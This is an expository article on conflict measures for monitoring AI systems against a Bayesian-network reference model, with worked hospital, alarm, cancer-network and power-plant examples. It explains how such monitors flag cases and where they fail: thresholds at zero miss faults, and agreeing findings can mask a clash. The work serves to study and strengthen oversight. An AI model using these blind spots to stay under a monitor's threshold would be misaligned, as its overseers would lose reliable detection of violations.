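# Conflict measures for comparing an AI system's probability distribution with a reference distribution

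## The monitored system, the reference model and what is compared

A conflict measure is a number that expresses how strongly two probabilistic models of the same variables disagree. To monitor an AI system, people use it to compare a model that represents the system with a reference model that describes how the system should behave. A monitoring program computes the measure while the system is in use and flags any value that passes a threshold for a responsible person to review.

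Some of these measures come from fault and anomaly detection, others from information theory, and they can rank the same systems in opposite orders. The choice among them depends on what the two models represent, how much of each can be inspected, and whether the concern is a single decision or the system's behavior over thousands of decisions.

### Distributions and Bayesian networks

Suppose a hospital treats an infection with drug A or drug B, and some of its patients are allergic to A. Each treatment is described by two random variables (quantities that take one of several values, each with some probability). Allergy is no or yes, and Drug is A or B. A joint distribution gives a probability to each combination of values. The hospital's reference distribution, N, gives .60 to no allergy and drug A, .30 to no allergy and drug B, .001 to allergy and drug A, and .099 to allergy and drug B.

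The last two numbers add up to .10, the marginal probability that a patient is allergic. Dividing .001 by .10 gives .01, the conditional probability that a patient receives A given that the patient is allergic, written N(A | yes). For patients without the allergy, the probability of receiving A is .60 divided by .90, or two thirds. The drug's probabilities differ between the two groups, so drug and allergy are dependent variables. They would be independent if the probabilities were the same in both groups.

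Four numbers fit in a small table. A table for twenty yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries, and nobody can write those down one by one. A Bayesian network gets around the full table by exploiting independence. Darwiche, in the review article *Bayesian Networks*, describes its two parts. One is a graph with a node for each variable and arrows that never form a loop. The other is a set of tables, one per variable, with the variable's probabilities given the values of its parents, the nodes from which arrows lead to it. The graph carries an assumption: for anyone who knows the values of a variable's parents, nothing else except what lies downstream of the variable tells them more about it. Graph and tables together fix exactly one joint distribution, which is the product of all the table entries that apply:

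P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, illustrates the formula with five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the season affects the pavement only through the other variables. If each variable had two values, the full joint distribution would need 31 separate numbers and the network only 11. The hospital's N has a single arrow, from Allergy to Drug. Its tables hold the .10 for allergy and the two conditional probabilities of drug A, .01 and two thirds. Multiplying .10 by .01 gives back the .001.

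A Bayesian network can be used to calculate the probability of any event that its variables can express. Pearl notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every network, but simulation can give approximate answers where exact ones take too long. Modellers often draw the arrows from cause to effect, but Onnes, Dastani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints* that formally the graph records only which variables are independent of which.

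### The monitoring arrangement

Researchers at Utrecht University have developed a way to monitor an AI system by comparing it with a Bayesian network. Onnes (2022) analysed the problem in *Monitoring AI systems*, and Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023) formalised it in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*. The AI system models a process in the world, called the target system, such as the course of patients' illnesses and treatments in a hospital. Developers train the AI system on data from that process, and in use it turns an input, such as a patient's symptoms, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Onnes and colleagues assume that the AI system represents a joint distribution S over its inputs and its output, but they assume nothing about its internal design, which may be a black box.

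The reference model N is a distribution over the same inputs and output, plus variables that describe the context. The monitor takes one input-output pair from the system and whatever context the hospital has on record, scores the pair against N, and either flags it or lets it pass.

The context variables address a problem that Onnes illustrates with a treatment adviser. Its developers train it for the general task on patient data from several hospitals, but the hospital that installs it has its own protocols. Advice that is accurate by the standards of the training data can be unacceptable there, and the developers could not have known this in advance. The monitor therefore conditions on the context, using N(input, output | context) instead of N(input, output), so the same network gives a different reference distribution for each context.

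*Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, a second paper from 2023, by Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, illustrates this with CHILD, a network that medical experts at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London helped to build for the preliminary diagnosis of congenital heart disease over the telephone. Four reported findings served as input and the disease as output, while the baby's age and whether it had suffered birth asphyxia (lack of oxygen at birth) made up the context. For the AI system, the researchers took the same network and summed out everything except input and output, so the system and the reference agreed perfectly when the context was ignored. For one set of findings, the simulated system returned the diagnosis Fallot, a heart defect. One version of the monitor flagged this diagnosis in only one of the six possible contexts, babies under three days old with birth asphyxia. The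 researchers say that they had no ground truth to settle whether a paediatric cardiologist would have objected to the diagnosis.

The same advice from a real system can also be acceptable by one reference and questionable by another. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (2018) compared the advice of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, with Dutch guidelines and then with American ones. The evaluators marked disagreement with orange or red flags, and they reported none against the American guidelines. They concluded that part of Watson's disagreement with the Dutch guidelines came from differences between the two countries' guidelines.

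Onnes insists that people decide what is right by setting the expectations from outside, and that monitoring itself is a technical operation that makes no value judgments. This is true of the arithmetic but less so of the monitor as a whole, because someone has to choose the measure and the threshold. The later paper says that this choice depends on how serious missed violations and false alarms are in the domain. For example, a hospital that sets a low threshold accepts more interruptions to its doctors in order to miss fewer bad prescriptions.

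### Descriptive and prescriptive references

Comparing observations with a model is an old technique in anomaly detection, the search for unusual data such as fraudulent card payments or a ship on an odd course. The model there is descriptive, meaning that it represents how the process usually goes, and analysts typically learn it from data collected under normal conditions. The reference in the Utrecht arrangement is prescriptive. It specifies what the system ought to do in a given context, and its builders take it mainly from human knowledge such as a treatment protocol. Onnes and colleagues therefore call it a normative model and stress that "norm" here does not mean a statistical average, although the two kinds of reference coincide when everyone follows the rule.

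What doctors do and what guidelines recommend can differ widely. *GP or ChatGPT?* compared the prescriptions of four general practitioners, one each from Ireland, the UK, the USA and Norway, for 24 written patient cases with each country's antibiotic guidelines. The doctors followed the guidelines between 58% and 92% of the time. Four doctors are a very small sample, but a descriptive model fitted to their answers would have counted many departures from the guidelines as normal. A descriptive model will also rate a treatment that the protocol requires for a rare condition as unusual if its data contain very few such cases.

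Agreement with doctors' actual decisions also depends on local facts that have little to do with the quality of the advice. The systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026) found that AI advice on breast cancer agreed with hospital teams from 23.2% to 93% of the time. Agreement on metastatic breast cancer was particularly low in one Chinese setting, partly because China had not yet approved a class of drugs that the system could recommend. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the reference is meant to express. A prescriptive model for a Chinese hospital should rule out drugs that the hospital cannot give, but it should do so through a restriction that someone has explicitly added.

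Onnes gives another reason not to learn the reference from data. A model trained on records of the target system would be a second model of the same process, much like the AI system it is supposed to check. This argument is convincing when both models learn from similar records, because they may then make the same mistakes.

Even a reference built around a rule can be wrong if its makers ask people the wrong question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs and a forum's rules on comments. For each code they showed 2,000 images or text snippets to people recruited online. One group said only whether certain features were present, such as a large dog, and the researchers then applied the rule mechanically. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke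 it. Twenty people judged each item in each condition. The first procedure produced more violations in all four settings, although the two should logically give the same result. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between conditions by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the first group what the judgment was for did not remove the gap. Machine-learning models trained on the feature labels also found more violations than human judges did. The codes were artificial and the models were not Bayesian networks, but a reference assembled from factual descriptions and an if-then rule could well be stricter than people's own judgments in the same way.

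A probabilistic reference must assign a probability to every combination, including those that no rule covers. In the hospital example, suppose the protocol forbids giving drug A to allergic patients and sets no other rule. The .001 that N assigns to an allergic patient receiving A roughly expresses the prohibition. The .60 and .30 for other patients make A twice as common as B, but they express no rule, since both drugs are acceptable for those patients. A distribution that people call normative will nearly always contain such probabilities, and a measure that compares probabilities cannot distinguish them from the ones that express rules.

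### One case or two whole distributions

The phrase "the system deviates from the reference" can mean two things, and each needs a different kind of measure. A case-level measure assesses whether a particular case fits N, for example whether advising drug A for an allergic patient is compatible with the model. A distribution-level measure assesses whether S and N differ as distributions, that is, whether the system, over its whole range of inputs, produces the various combinations with different probabilities than the reference does. The number of models a measure uses does not determine which kind it is. The Bayes factor, which Onnes mentions, divides the probability of a case under one model by its probability under another, but it still scores a single case.

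The answers can differ. A system whose distribution equals N will still give drug A to an allergic patient once in a thousand treatments, and that patient's case deserves a flag. A system can also drift far from N while each of its decisions is acceptable on its own.

The people running the monitor also know more about N than about S. They or their colleagues built N, so they can compute any probability from it. For S, they have only the pairs that the system has produced so far. This is enough for a case-level measure that uses only N. Onnes sees a serious obstacle to distribution-level measures, because computing them requires either running the system on every possible input or having full access to its workings, which the monitor lacks. This is a good objection to computing the measures exactly, but a weaker one to estimating them, since a monitor that keeps a log can count how often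 each combination occurs. In the hospital, a log of a few thousand patients would give fairly good estimates of three of the four frequencies, but the estimate of the one that matters most, at .001, would rest on a handful of patients.

Two complications affect what we can infer about S from such a log. First, a joint distribution over inputs and outputs includes how often each input occurs, and the system does not determine which patients it is given. Watson for Oncology's evaluators, for example, tested it on synthetic patients, which was a sensible way to find disagreements with the guidelines. They acknowledged, however, that the result did not measure how often Watson would agree with the guidelines on real patients. Second, the log depends on how the system turns probabilities into answers. In the paper on thresholds, Onnes and colleagues assume that the system always returns its most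 probable output. The log then shows a single answer for each input, even where S spreads its probability over several, so the observed pairs need not follow S.

### Three systems and one reference

In the hospital example, the protocol is fixed, so N is the reference model already conditioned on the context. The only unacceptable combination is drug A for an allergic patient. Three AI systems advise on treatment, with the following distributions.

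| | No allergy, drug A | No allergy, drug B | Allergy, drug A | Allergy, drug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | .60 | .30 | .001 | .099 |
| S1 | .50 | .40 | .001 | .099 |
| S2 | .60 | .30 | .021 | .079 |
| S3 | .4667 | .2333 | .003 | .297 |

These are the frequencies of the advice that each system actually gives. If all three instead always returned their most likely output, each would give A to every patient without the allergy and B to every patient with it, and no violation would occur.

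Out of a thousand patients, S1 gives drug B to a hundred without the allergy who would have received A under N, and nobody is worse off by the protocol's standards. S2 treats patients without the allergy exactly as N does, but it gives A to 21% of allergic patients instead of 1%. This changes the treatment of only twenty patients per thousand, all of whom are allergic to the drug they now receive. S3 has the same conditional probabilities as N for both kinds of patient, but 30% of its patients are allergic instead of 10%, so it produces three violations per thousand patients instead of the one expected under N.

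A case-level measure based on N gives the same result for an allergic patient who receives drug A, whichever of the three systems gave the advice. Only the frequency of such patients distinguishes the systems. A monitor that counts all differences from N ranks S3 first and S2 last. If it counts only violations, S2 is far ahead, S3 is second, and S1 is no worse than the reference. A hospital that wants to know whether the adviser itself misbehaves would not want the monitor to flag S3, but one that has to treat the allergic reactions might.

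## Data conflict: findings that do not fit together under one model

The simplest case-level measure is the probability that the reference model gives to the case. In the hospital, N gives .001 to an allergic patient receiving drug A and at least .099 to every other combination. A monitor that flags every case with a probability below .01 therefore catches all the violations and nothing else. This works because the model has only two variables. In a model with many variables, every case is improbable, so acceptable cases fall below any fixed threshold too.

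### Low probability as an alarm

With twenty yes-or-no variables, the average combination has a probability of less than one in a million. Laskey (2013, first published in 1991) concludes in *Conflict and Surprise* that a combination can count as improbable only relative to the others that might have occurred.

The most probable outcome can also be suspicious. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Its probability is only about 1 in 38,000, and nearly every run of 100 tosses includes some tails. Seeing 100 heads would therefore be a good reason to doubt the 90% figure, but a check for low-probability sequences would not flag this one, because every other sequence is less probable. *SCOPED* (2025) describes the same effect for continuous quantities. In a bell-shaped distribution over many dimensions, the density is highest at the center,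 yet almost all of the probability lies in a thin shell some distance away.

Neural networks that model the distribution of images often give a higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to familiar ones. This has caused trouble for people who use these networks to detect unfamiliar images. Researchers disagree about the reason. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three explanations: the thin-shell effect, errors in the estimated distributions, and the influence of low-level image features that most datasets share. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues defend likelihood in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025). It performed about as well as the leading methods when they computed it on the internal representations of a pre-trained network instead of on the pixels.

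So how anomalous a case looks depends heavily on which variables the model contains and how finely it divides them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a model that tracks the frequency of each breed of dog. An ordinary dog will typically look a hundred times more anomalous than any cat under the model's likelihoods. The hospital would have the same problem if N distinguished a hundred brands of drug B, because each brand would be rare even though the treatment is common.

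Data that are very improbable under a model may come from outside the domain it was built for, or from a rare case within it. Kim and Valtorta (2013), in *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, first published in 1995, imagine a user who gives data from the moon to a system for classifying the earth's geological resources. These data would be very improbable under the model, but so would data from an unusual earth sample that the system can classify well. The user should distrust the system's answer only for the moon data.

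### Habbema's surprise index

In 1976 Habbema, who worked on medical diagnosis, proposed the surprise index, which measures how improbable a case is relative to other possible cases. The index is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations of findings that are no more probable than the case itself. If the model is right, this sum is the share of cases that are at least as improbable as this one. According to *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990), Habbema considered a threshold between 1% and 10% realistic.

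For an allergic patient who receives drug A, the index under N is .001, or 0.1%, because no combination is rarer. For an allergic patient who correctly receives drug B, the index is .001 plus .099, or 10%, which is at the upper end of Habbema's range. The index is low even for this correct treatment because few patients are allergic.

Laskey rejects the index as intractable, and so do Jensen and colleagues. To compute it exactly, a program has to compare the case with every other combination of findings, and each additional yes-or-no finding doubles the number of combinations. Forty findings have about a trillion. The objection applies less to estimating the index. A program can draw ten thousand simulated cases from the model and count how many are no more probable than the real one, which is accurate enough for a threshold of 1%. The program must compute the probability of each simulated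 case, which is quick only when the findings cover all or most of the network's variables.

### The conflict measure

Jensen and colleagues, who worked at Aalborg University in Denmark, looked for something that a program could compute while it was updating the network anyway. They start from the idea that correct findings from one coherent case should support each other. A finding here is the observed value of a variable. If a patient has one symptom of a disease, the other symptoms become more likely, so the joint probability of the symptoms should be higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Data conflict is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

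conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [ P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y) ]

If the findings are independent, the product of their individual probabilities equals their joint probability, and the conflict is 0. Findings that support each other give a negative value. A positive value means that the findings occur together less often than they would if they were independent, which Jensen and colleagues take as a sign of possible conflict. Each additional unit doubles the ratio of the product to the joint probability. Adding findings makes both of these smaller, so a long list does not produce a high value just because of its length. The coin tosses are independent, so the conflict is 0 for every sequence. This removes the false alarms, but it also means that the measure cannot detect the suspicious 100 heads.

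Jensen and colleagues illustrate the measure with a burglar alarm. Mr. Holmes's alarm also responds to earthquakes, so he installs a seismometer that he can read from his office. It can show no vibrations, small vibrations (typical of an earthquake) or large vibrations (typical of a person walking around in the house). His neighbor calls to say the alarm has gone off, but the seismometer shows no vibrations.

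Ordinary updating of the network exposes a contradiction only when the findings are strictly impossible together. Here, Kjærulff's (2005) lecture slides, *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, give the probability of a burglary after both findings as .38, which looks unremarkable. The slides put the probability of no vibrations at .44, that of an alarm at .55, and that of both together at .012. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 24% of cases instead of 1.2%. These rounded figures give a conflict of 4.3, and Jensen and colleagues report 4.5. The surprise index is 3%, so both measures would flag the findings at most of the thresholds discussed so far.

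In the hospital they diverge more. The following values are for N.

| Case | Probability | Surprise index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy, drug A | .60 | 100% | −0.15 |
| No allergy, drug B | .30 | 40% | 0.26 |
| Allergy, drug A | .001 | 0.1% | 5.91 |
| Allergy, drug B | .099 | 10% | −1.31 |

The violation stands out on both measures. The allergic patient who receives drug B now has the lowest conflict, because the rarity of the allergy lowers the product and the joint probability by the same factor. But the conflict is positive for a patient without the allergy who receives drug B, even though that treatment is acceptable. Of all patients, 39.9% receive B, but only a third of those without the allergy do, so the two findings occur together slightly less often than they would by chance. A monitor with a threshold of 0 would flag these patients, who make up 30% of the total.

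Zero therefore naturally separates findings that support each other from findings that do not, but it can be a poor threshold for an alarm. Laskey constructs a model of two variables with three values each in which the conflict is positive 55% of the time even though the model is correct. The positive values in that example are tiny, none above 0.03, and Laskey proves that the average conflict over cases drawn from the model is never positive, so the size of a positive value matters more than its sign. Jensen and colleagues acknowledged in 1990 that they did not yet know how to interpret particular positive values. To interpret them, Laskey treated the product in the formula as the prediction of a rival model in which all findings are independent.

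### Splitting a conflict into parts

If a monitor reports a conflict among fifty findings, someone has to find out which of them clash. The measure is helpful here because it splits into a sum. Suppose that the findings fall into two groups, x, y, z and u, v. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by the joint probability of each group gives

conf(x, y, z, u, v) = conf(x, y, z) + conf(u, v) + log₂ [ P(x, y, z) × P(u, v) / P(x, y, z, u, v) ]

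The first two terms are the conflicts within each group. The last is the conflict between the groups, with each group treated as a single finding. Jensen and colleagues call the conflict between groups "local" and the total conflict "global".

Their software, HUGIN, obtains all these terms as a by-product of its normal calculations. It first rearranges the Bayesian network into a junction tree, whose nodes are overlapping clusters of variables. Each cluster has a table of joint probabilities for its few variables. If two clusters share a variable, every cluster on the path between them also contains it, so neighboring clusters can pass all the necessary information through their shared variables. When a user enters a finding, the program sets to zero every table entry that contradicts it. It then passes sums from cluster to cluster toward one chosen cluster. The entries in that cluster's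 table then add up to the joint probability of all the findings. The hospital's N needs only one cluster. Entering "allergy" and "drug A" sets three of its four entries to zero and leaves .001.

The probability of each separate finding is available before anyone enters a finding. Wherever messages from two branches of the tree meet, the same kind of sum gives the joint probability of the findings in each branch, which is then used to calculate the local conflict. Jensen and colleagues found the extra time and memory negligible. They mention as a drawback that the junction tree determines how the findings are grouped, and an expert might group them differently.

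A large negative term in the sum can also cancel a positive one and hide a conflict. Kim and Valtorta give the example of a fictitious network for breast and liver cancer, in which a positive palpation is associated with women and diabetes with men. Under their model, palpation has probability .252, diabetes .247, and both together .0452, which gives a conflict of 0.46. A positive X-ray, with probability .365, is consistent with either cancer. The joint probability of all three findings is .0388, so the conflict between the X-ray and the other two is −1.23 and the total is −0.77. A monitor that checks only the total would miss the conflict between palpation and diabetes, but checking the pair as well would reveal it.

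### A wrong value in MUNIN

Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders from electrical recordings. MUNIN's builders had already tried to handle unforeseen cases by adding a state called "other" to some variables. The probability of a finding given an unspecified "other" cause is hard to estimate, so the builders had to adjust these probabilities by feeding the network conflicting data until "other" became probable where it should. The extra states also enlarged the junction tree and could detect only local problems.

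The test used the part of the network for a single muscle, the abductor pollicis brevis in the thumb. The researchers asked the model's builder, Steen Andreassen, for a complete set of normal findings and were surprised that these gave a global conflict of 23.3, which means the findings were about ten million times less probable together than if they had been independent. The local values pointed to one cluster in the tree and to the findings passed to it from two other clusters. When the researchers went back to Andreassen, he saw that he had given one amplitude as 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the global conflict was −1.5.

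They then entered typical findings for a patient with moderate proximal myopathy, a muscle disease, and the conflict was strongly negative, as it should be when findings point to the same disease. Next they combined a healthy patient's findings with the assumption that the patient had the disease. The assumption was compatible with a couple of the normal findings individually but conflicted with the full set. A handful of trials on one network is too few to estimate how often the measure would miss an error or raise a false alarm. The first trial is still good evidence that the measure can find a mistake, because nobody had planted the wrong value.

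### Conflict or rare case

A high conflict value does not distinguish a wrong finding from a correct finding in a rare situation. If the model includes the rare situation, however, there is a way to check whether it would account for the conflict. Let H be a hypothesis, such as a rare disease, and treat it as one more finding. The joint probability of the findings and H is the joint probability of the findings multiplied by P(H | x, …, y), so

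conf(x, …, y, H) = conf(x, …, y) + log₂ [ P(H) / P(H | x, …, y) ]

The new total is 0 or less, and H can explain the conflict away, if

log₂ [ P(H | x, …, y) / P(H) ] ≥ conf(x, …, y)

The findings must raise the probability of H by at least the factor by which their joint probability falls short of the product of their individual probabilities. A program can calculate the left-hand side for every state of every variable, so nobody has to think of the right hypothesis in advance.

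Jensen and colleagues add a flood to Mr. Holmes's network as another possible cause of the alarm, with a probability of .001. The conflict between the alarm and the seismometer is still 4.5, because floods are too rare to make the combination much more common. For the flood, the left-hand side is 5.6, which exceeds 4.5, so a flood can explain the conflict. But 5.6 corresponds to a rise in the probability of a flood from .001 to only about .05. A hypothesis can pass this test and still be improbable, because the test shows only that the findings would be coherent if the hypothesis were true. Holmes gets further evidence when he looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, which raises the probability of a flood to .84. In Kjærulff's version of the example, with somewhat different probabilities, the rain reduces the conflict from 4.4 to −0.35 in base 2.

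Laskey expects that if a rare hypothesis is the true explanation, independent evidence for it will typically lower the conflict. She still advises users to look closely at any case that was initially very improbable, even one that the model covers, because the model's builders may have taken less care over situations they hardly ever expected to see. The test cannot help with the moon rock, because a model of the earth's resources has no variable for the moon.

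### Sensors in a power plant

The largest trials of the measure come from industry. *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2006) describes work with a Danish energy consortium that wanted an alert system for a coal-fired power plant. The engineers could not list the possible faults or describe how they would affect the sensor readings, and faults were too rare to learn from data. Nielsen and Jensen therefore learned a Bayesian network from normal operation alone. This network is a descriptive reference in the sense used earlier, and they used it to compute the conflict among the sensor readings at each moment.

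The researchers had 9,600 snapshots of the plant running at 90 to 100% of capacity, each with 87 readings, and built the network for one of its four coal mills. They then analyzed recordings of two faults, each with 1,441 snapshots, and discussed the results with the engineers only afterwards. In one recording, a pipe carrying coal into the plant clogged. The conflict was positive from snapshot 1,136 onward, and the engineers put the start of the blockage between snapshots 1,100 and 1,144. In the other, a temperature sensor was faulty, and the conflict values suggested that the fault had begun before the first snapshot, which the engineers confirmed.

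To find the source of a conflict, the program removes the reading whose removal lowers the conflict most, recalculates, and repeats until the conflict falls below the threshold. It does this by using the formula for adding a hypothesis in reverse. For the clogged pipe, removing the reading for the coal's water content resolved the whole conflict, even though that sensor was working. The network had no variable for a blockage, and water content was the closest variable it had that could explain the mismatch between the readings. For the faulty temperature sensor, the program picked out six values, four of which the engineers considered relevant. The other two were target settings rather than sensor readings, though they did conflict with what the sensors measured.

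In a third recording, very wet coal made the plant hard to regulate, which was unusual but not a fault. The conflict averaged −7.44 and was negative in all but a few snapshots, so a threshold of 0 would have given almost no warning of the wet coal. The average was still clearly higher than during normal operation in the clogged-pipe recording, when it was about −20.

The weakness of that threshold was clearer in simulated data from an oil production facility with 140 sensors. The simulation introduced small and large faults, such as leaks, into the pumping and cooling systems. The large faults changed the conflict value visibly and the small ones much less, but the value stayed negative throughout, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 would have missed every fault. Many sensors in such a plant move together, and their agreement outweighed the few readings that clashed, as the X-ray did in the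 cancer example. Nielsen and Jensen recommend setting the threshold from values seen in normal operation and watching for jumps.

They also tested an automatic way to detect jumps. It fits one bell curve to the most recent conflict values and another to somewhat older ones, and raises an alert when the first predicts the latest values much better than the second. The results depended heavily on how many values went into each curve. On the clogged-pipe recording, the score rose when the pipe clogged, but also when the operators briefly reduced the plant's output, so someone would still have had to check whether the change was deliberate.

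## Conflict as a comparison with a rival model

In the rival model that Laskey used to interpret data conflict, every finding is as frequent as under the reference model but none depends on any other. Data conflict is therefore the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of a case under one model divided by its probability under another:

score(x) = log₂ [ R(x) / N(x) ]

Here x is the case, N the reference model and R the rival. In the hospital example, the probability that a patient is allergic and receives drug A is .10 × .601, or .0601, under R and .001 under N. The ratio is 60.1, and its logarithm is the conflict of 5.91 found earlier. R describes a prescriber who uses A and B in the usual proportions without looking at the allergy record. A positive conflict means that this prescriber would have been more likely to produce the case than one who follows N.

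### Straw models

Any other distribution over the same variables can serve as the rival. The ideal choice would be the distribution that cases follow when N does not apply. Call it O, and suppose that N fails to apply with a small probability ε. By Bayes' rule, the odds that N does not apply to a case x are then

ε / (1 − ε) × O(x) / N(x)

If ε is one in a thousand, the probability that N has failed reaches 50% only when a case is about a thousand times more probable under O than under N, which is a score of about 10.

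Nobody has O. People build a simple model to avoid working out what happens in all the rare circumstances it leaves out, and anyone who had worked that out would already have a better model. Laskey therefore proposes a straw model, which is easy to compute. It isn't taken seriously as a description of the world, but it should fit better than N in some of the situations where N goes wrong.

A slightly earlier paper, *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013, first published in 1990), shows what Laskey wanted the score for. A household robot finds its necklace missing and suspects the maid. A co-worker then vouches for the maid's honesty, which conflicts with the robot's model. The robot starts to look for explanations that the model left out, and remembers that the children had been playing in the room. The score is meant to start the search for a better model, so it has to be available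 before that model exists. In that paper Laskey calculated the score without a rival model, by dividing the probability of the case by the average probability of a case under the same model. For the hospital this average is .46, so the violation scores .002 and a correctly treated allergic patient scores .22. Laskey later judged this calculation intractable for large networks.

Laskey also describes a straw model for a single variable in a Bayesian network. It assumes that some unlisted exception has cut the arrows leading to that variable, so the variable no longer depends on its parents. When the monitor observes the variable and its parents, the ratio is the variable's probability under the exception divided by its normal probability given its parents. Cutting the arrow from Allergy to Drug and keeping the overall frequency of drug A gives .601 divided by .01, again 60.1. In a larger network,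 a separate ratio for each variable would help locate the part of the model that has failed. When some variables are unobserved, however, Laskey found that the calculation takes about as much work as adding the exception to the model.

### A cap on false alarms

Laskey proves that if the cases come from N, the probability that the score exceeds K is less than 2^−K for any rival R. For every case whose score exceeds K, R(x) is more than 2^K times N(x), so the total probability of these cases under R is more than 2^K times their total probability under N. The total under R cannot exceed 1, so the total under N must be less than 2^−K.

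This is an instance of Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, the probability that it is 1/a or more is at most a. The ratio R(x)/N(x) is never negative, and its average under N is at most 1 because multiplying each ratio by N(x) cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of probabilities under R.

Statisticians now call a quantity with this property an e-value. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that the name dates only from about 2020, although likelihood ratios have been in use for a century, and they explain the idea as a bet. A skeptic of N pays one dollar for a contract that returns R(x)/N(x) dollars once the case is known. Anyone who believes N should be willing to sell the contract, because its expected payout under N is at most a dollar. A large payout is therefore evidence against N. In the hospital example, the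 contract based on the independent model pays 40 cents for an allergic patient who receives drug B and $60.10 for one who receives drug A.

To flag at most a share a of the cases that N produces, a monitor can set its threshold at log₂(1/a), which is 4.32 for 5% and 6.64 for 1%. The violation, at 5.91, passes the 5% threshold but not the 1% threshold, even though N produces such a case only once in a thousand. The 1% threshold is therefore far stricter than necessary. According to *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024), the cap is exact only when the ratio takes just two values, 0 and 1/a. Ramdas and Wang note that anyone who knows how the ratio is distributed under N can choose a lower threshold with the same guarantee. In the hospital, every threshold between 0.26 and 5.91 flags exactly one case in a thousand under N. In a large network, a program could find such a threshold by simulating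 cases from N, though checking a very low rate would take a great many cases.

The guarantee fails if someone chooses the rival after seeing the case. As Laskey notes, one can always find a model in hindsight that predicted the observed data exactly. The ratio is then 1/N(x), and its average under N is the number of possible cases instead of 1. There are 4 possible cases in the hospital example and more than a million with twenty yes-or-no variables, so very large ratios would be common.

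The cap also applies only to cases drawn from N, which are not the same as acceptable cases. An adviser that gave drug B to every patient would never break the protocol, but a monitor using the independent rival and a threshold of 0.25 would flag every patient without the allergy. These patients make up 90% of the total, whereas the theorem limits flags to 84% when the cases come from N. The theorem therefore caps false alarms only to the extent that acceptable behavior follows the reference distribution, including the probabilities in it that express no rule.

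The guarantee is weaker still for missed violations. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, apply the same argument to the inverse ratio N(x)/R(x), which averages 1 if the cases come from R. R(x)/N(x) is therefore b or lower in at most a share b of cases. They stress that this bound requires a rival that really generates the cases, whereas the cap on flags requires only N. Even with such a rival, the bound is of little use to a monitor. It limits how often the ratio falls far below 1, but a monitor with a threshold of 4.32 also misses every case whose ratio lies between 1 and 20.

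### The average score and the threshold of 0

Under N, the average score is minus the relative entropy between N and R, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. The average score is therefore never positive, even though the ratio itself averages 1, because the logarithm falls more for a ratio below 1 than it rises for a ratio equally far above 1. For example, ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but their logarithms, −1 and 0.58, average −0.21.

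The average is −0.14 for the hospital and the independent rival. It is lower when the findings depend more strongly on each other, because the independent rival then fits worse. This explains the strongly negative conflict values of the coal-fired power plant in normal operation.

The average score can be negative even when most scores are positive. For example, Laskey's model with the following probabilities has a positive conflict in 55% of its own cases.

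| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | .1125 | .11 | .11 |
| x2 | .1125 | .11 | .11 |
| x3 | .11 | .1125 | .1125 |

The variables are almost independent. Five of the nine combinations have a probability of .11, and the independent model gives each of them slightly more than that. Their scores are positive, .007 for four and .029 for the fifth. The other four combinations score −.014, which is just enough to bring the average below 0. The theorem allows this many positive scores because at K = 0 it only limits them to less than 100% of cases.

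### How the choice of rival decides the verdict

Kim and Valtorta showed that two reasonable straw models can lead to different conclusions about the same case. In their fictitious cancer network, a positive X-ray hid the conflict between a positive palpation and diabetes. They wrote a program that builds a different rival from the original network. A person only has to label the variables as diseases, findings or others. The program deletes the others, which here are age, gender and alcohol. It then builds a two-layer model in which the diseases are independent of each other and every disease can influence every finding, with probabilities calculated from the original network.

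| Findings | Reference model | Independent model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palpation, diabetes | .0452 | .0622 | .0619 |
| Palpation, diabetes, X-ray | .0388 | .0227 | .0551 |

For the first pair of findings, both rivals fit better than the reference, with scores of about 0.45. With the X-ray added, the independent model scores −0.77, which indicates no conflict, and the two-layer model scores 0.51. The independent model now fits worse than the reference because it contains no cancers that could explain why the X-ray agrees with the other findings. The two-layer model keeps the cancers and can explain the X-ray as well as the reference can, so its score reflects the remaining difference between them, which is whether one patient is likely to show signs typical of women together with signs typical of men.

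A score of 0.51 is still weak evidence, because it corresponds to a ratio of 1.42, and the theorem allows a ratio that high in up to 70% of the reference model's own cases. Kim and Valtorta emphasize that a positive score does not show the model to be bad. They tried their method on only a few small examples and did not establish when it works better than the independent model. A rival made by simplifying the reference also keeps any assumptions that the simplification doesn't remove. For example, a disease missing from the original network is also missing from the two-layer model.

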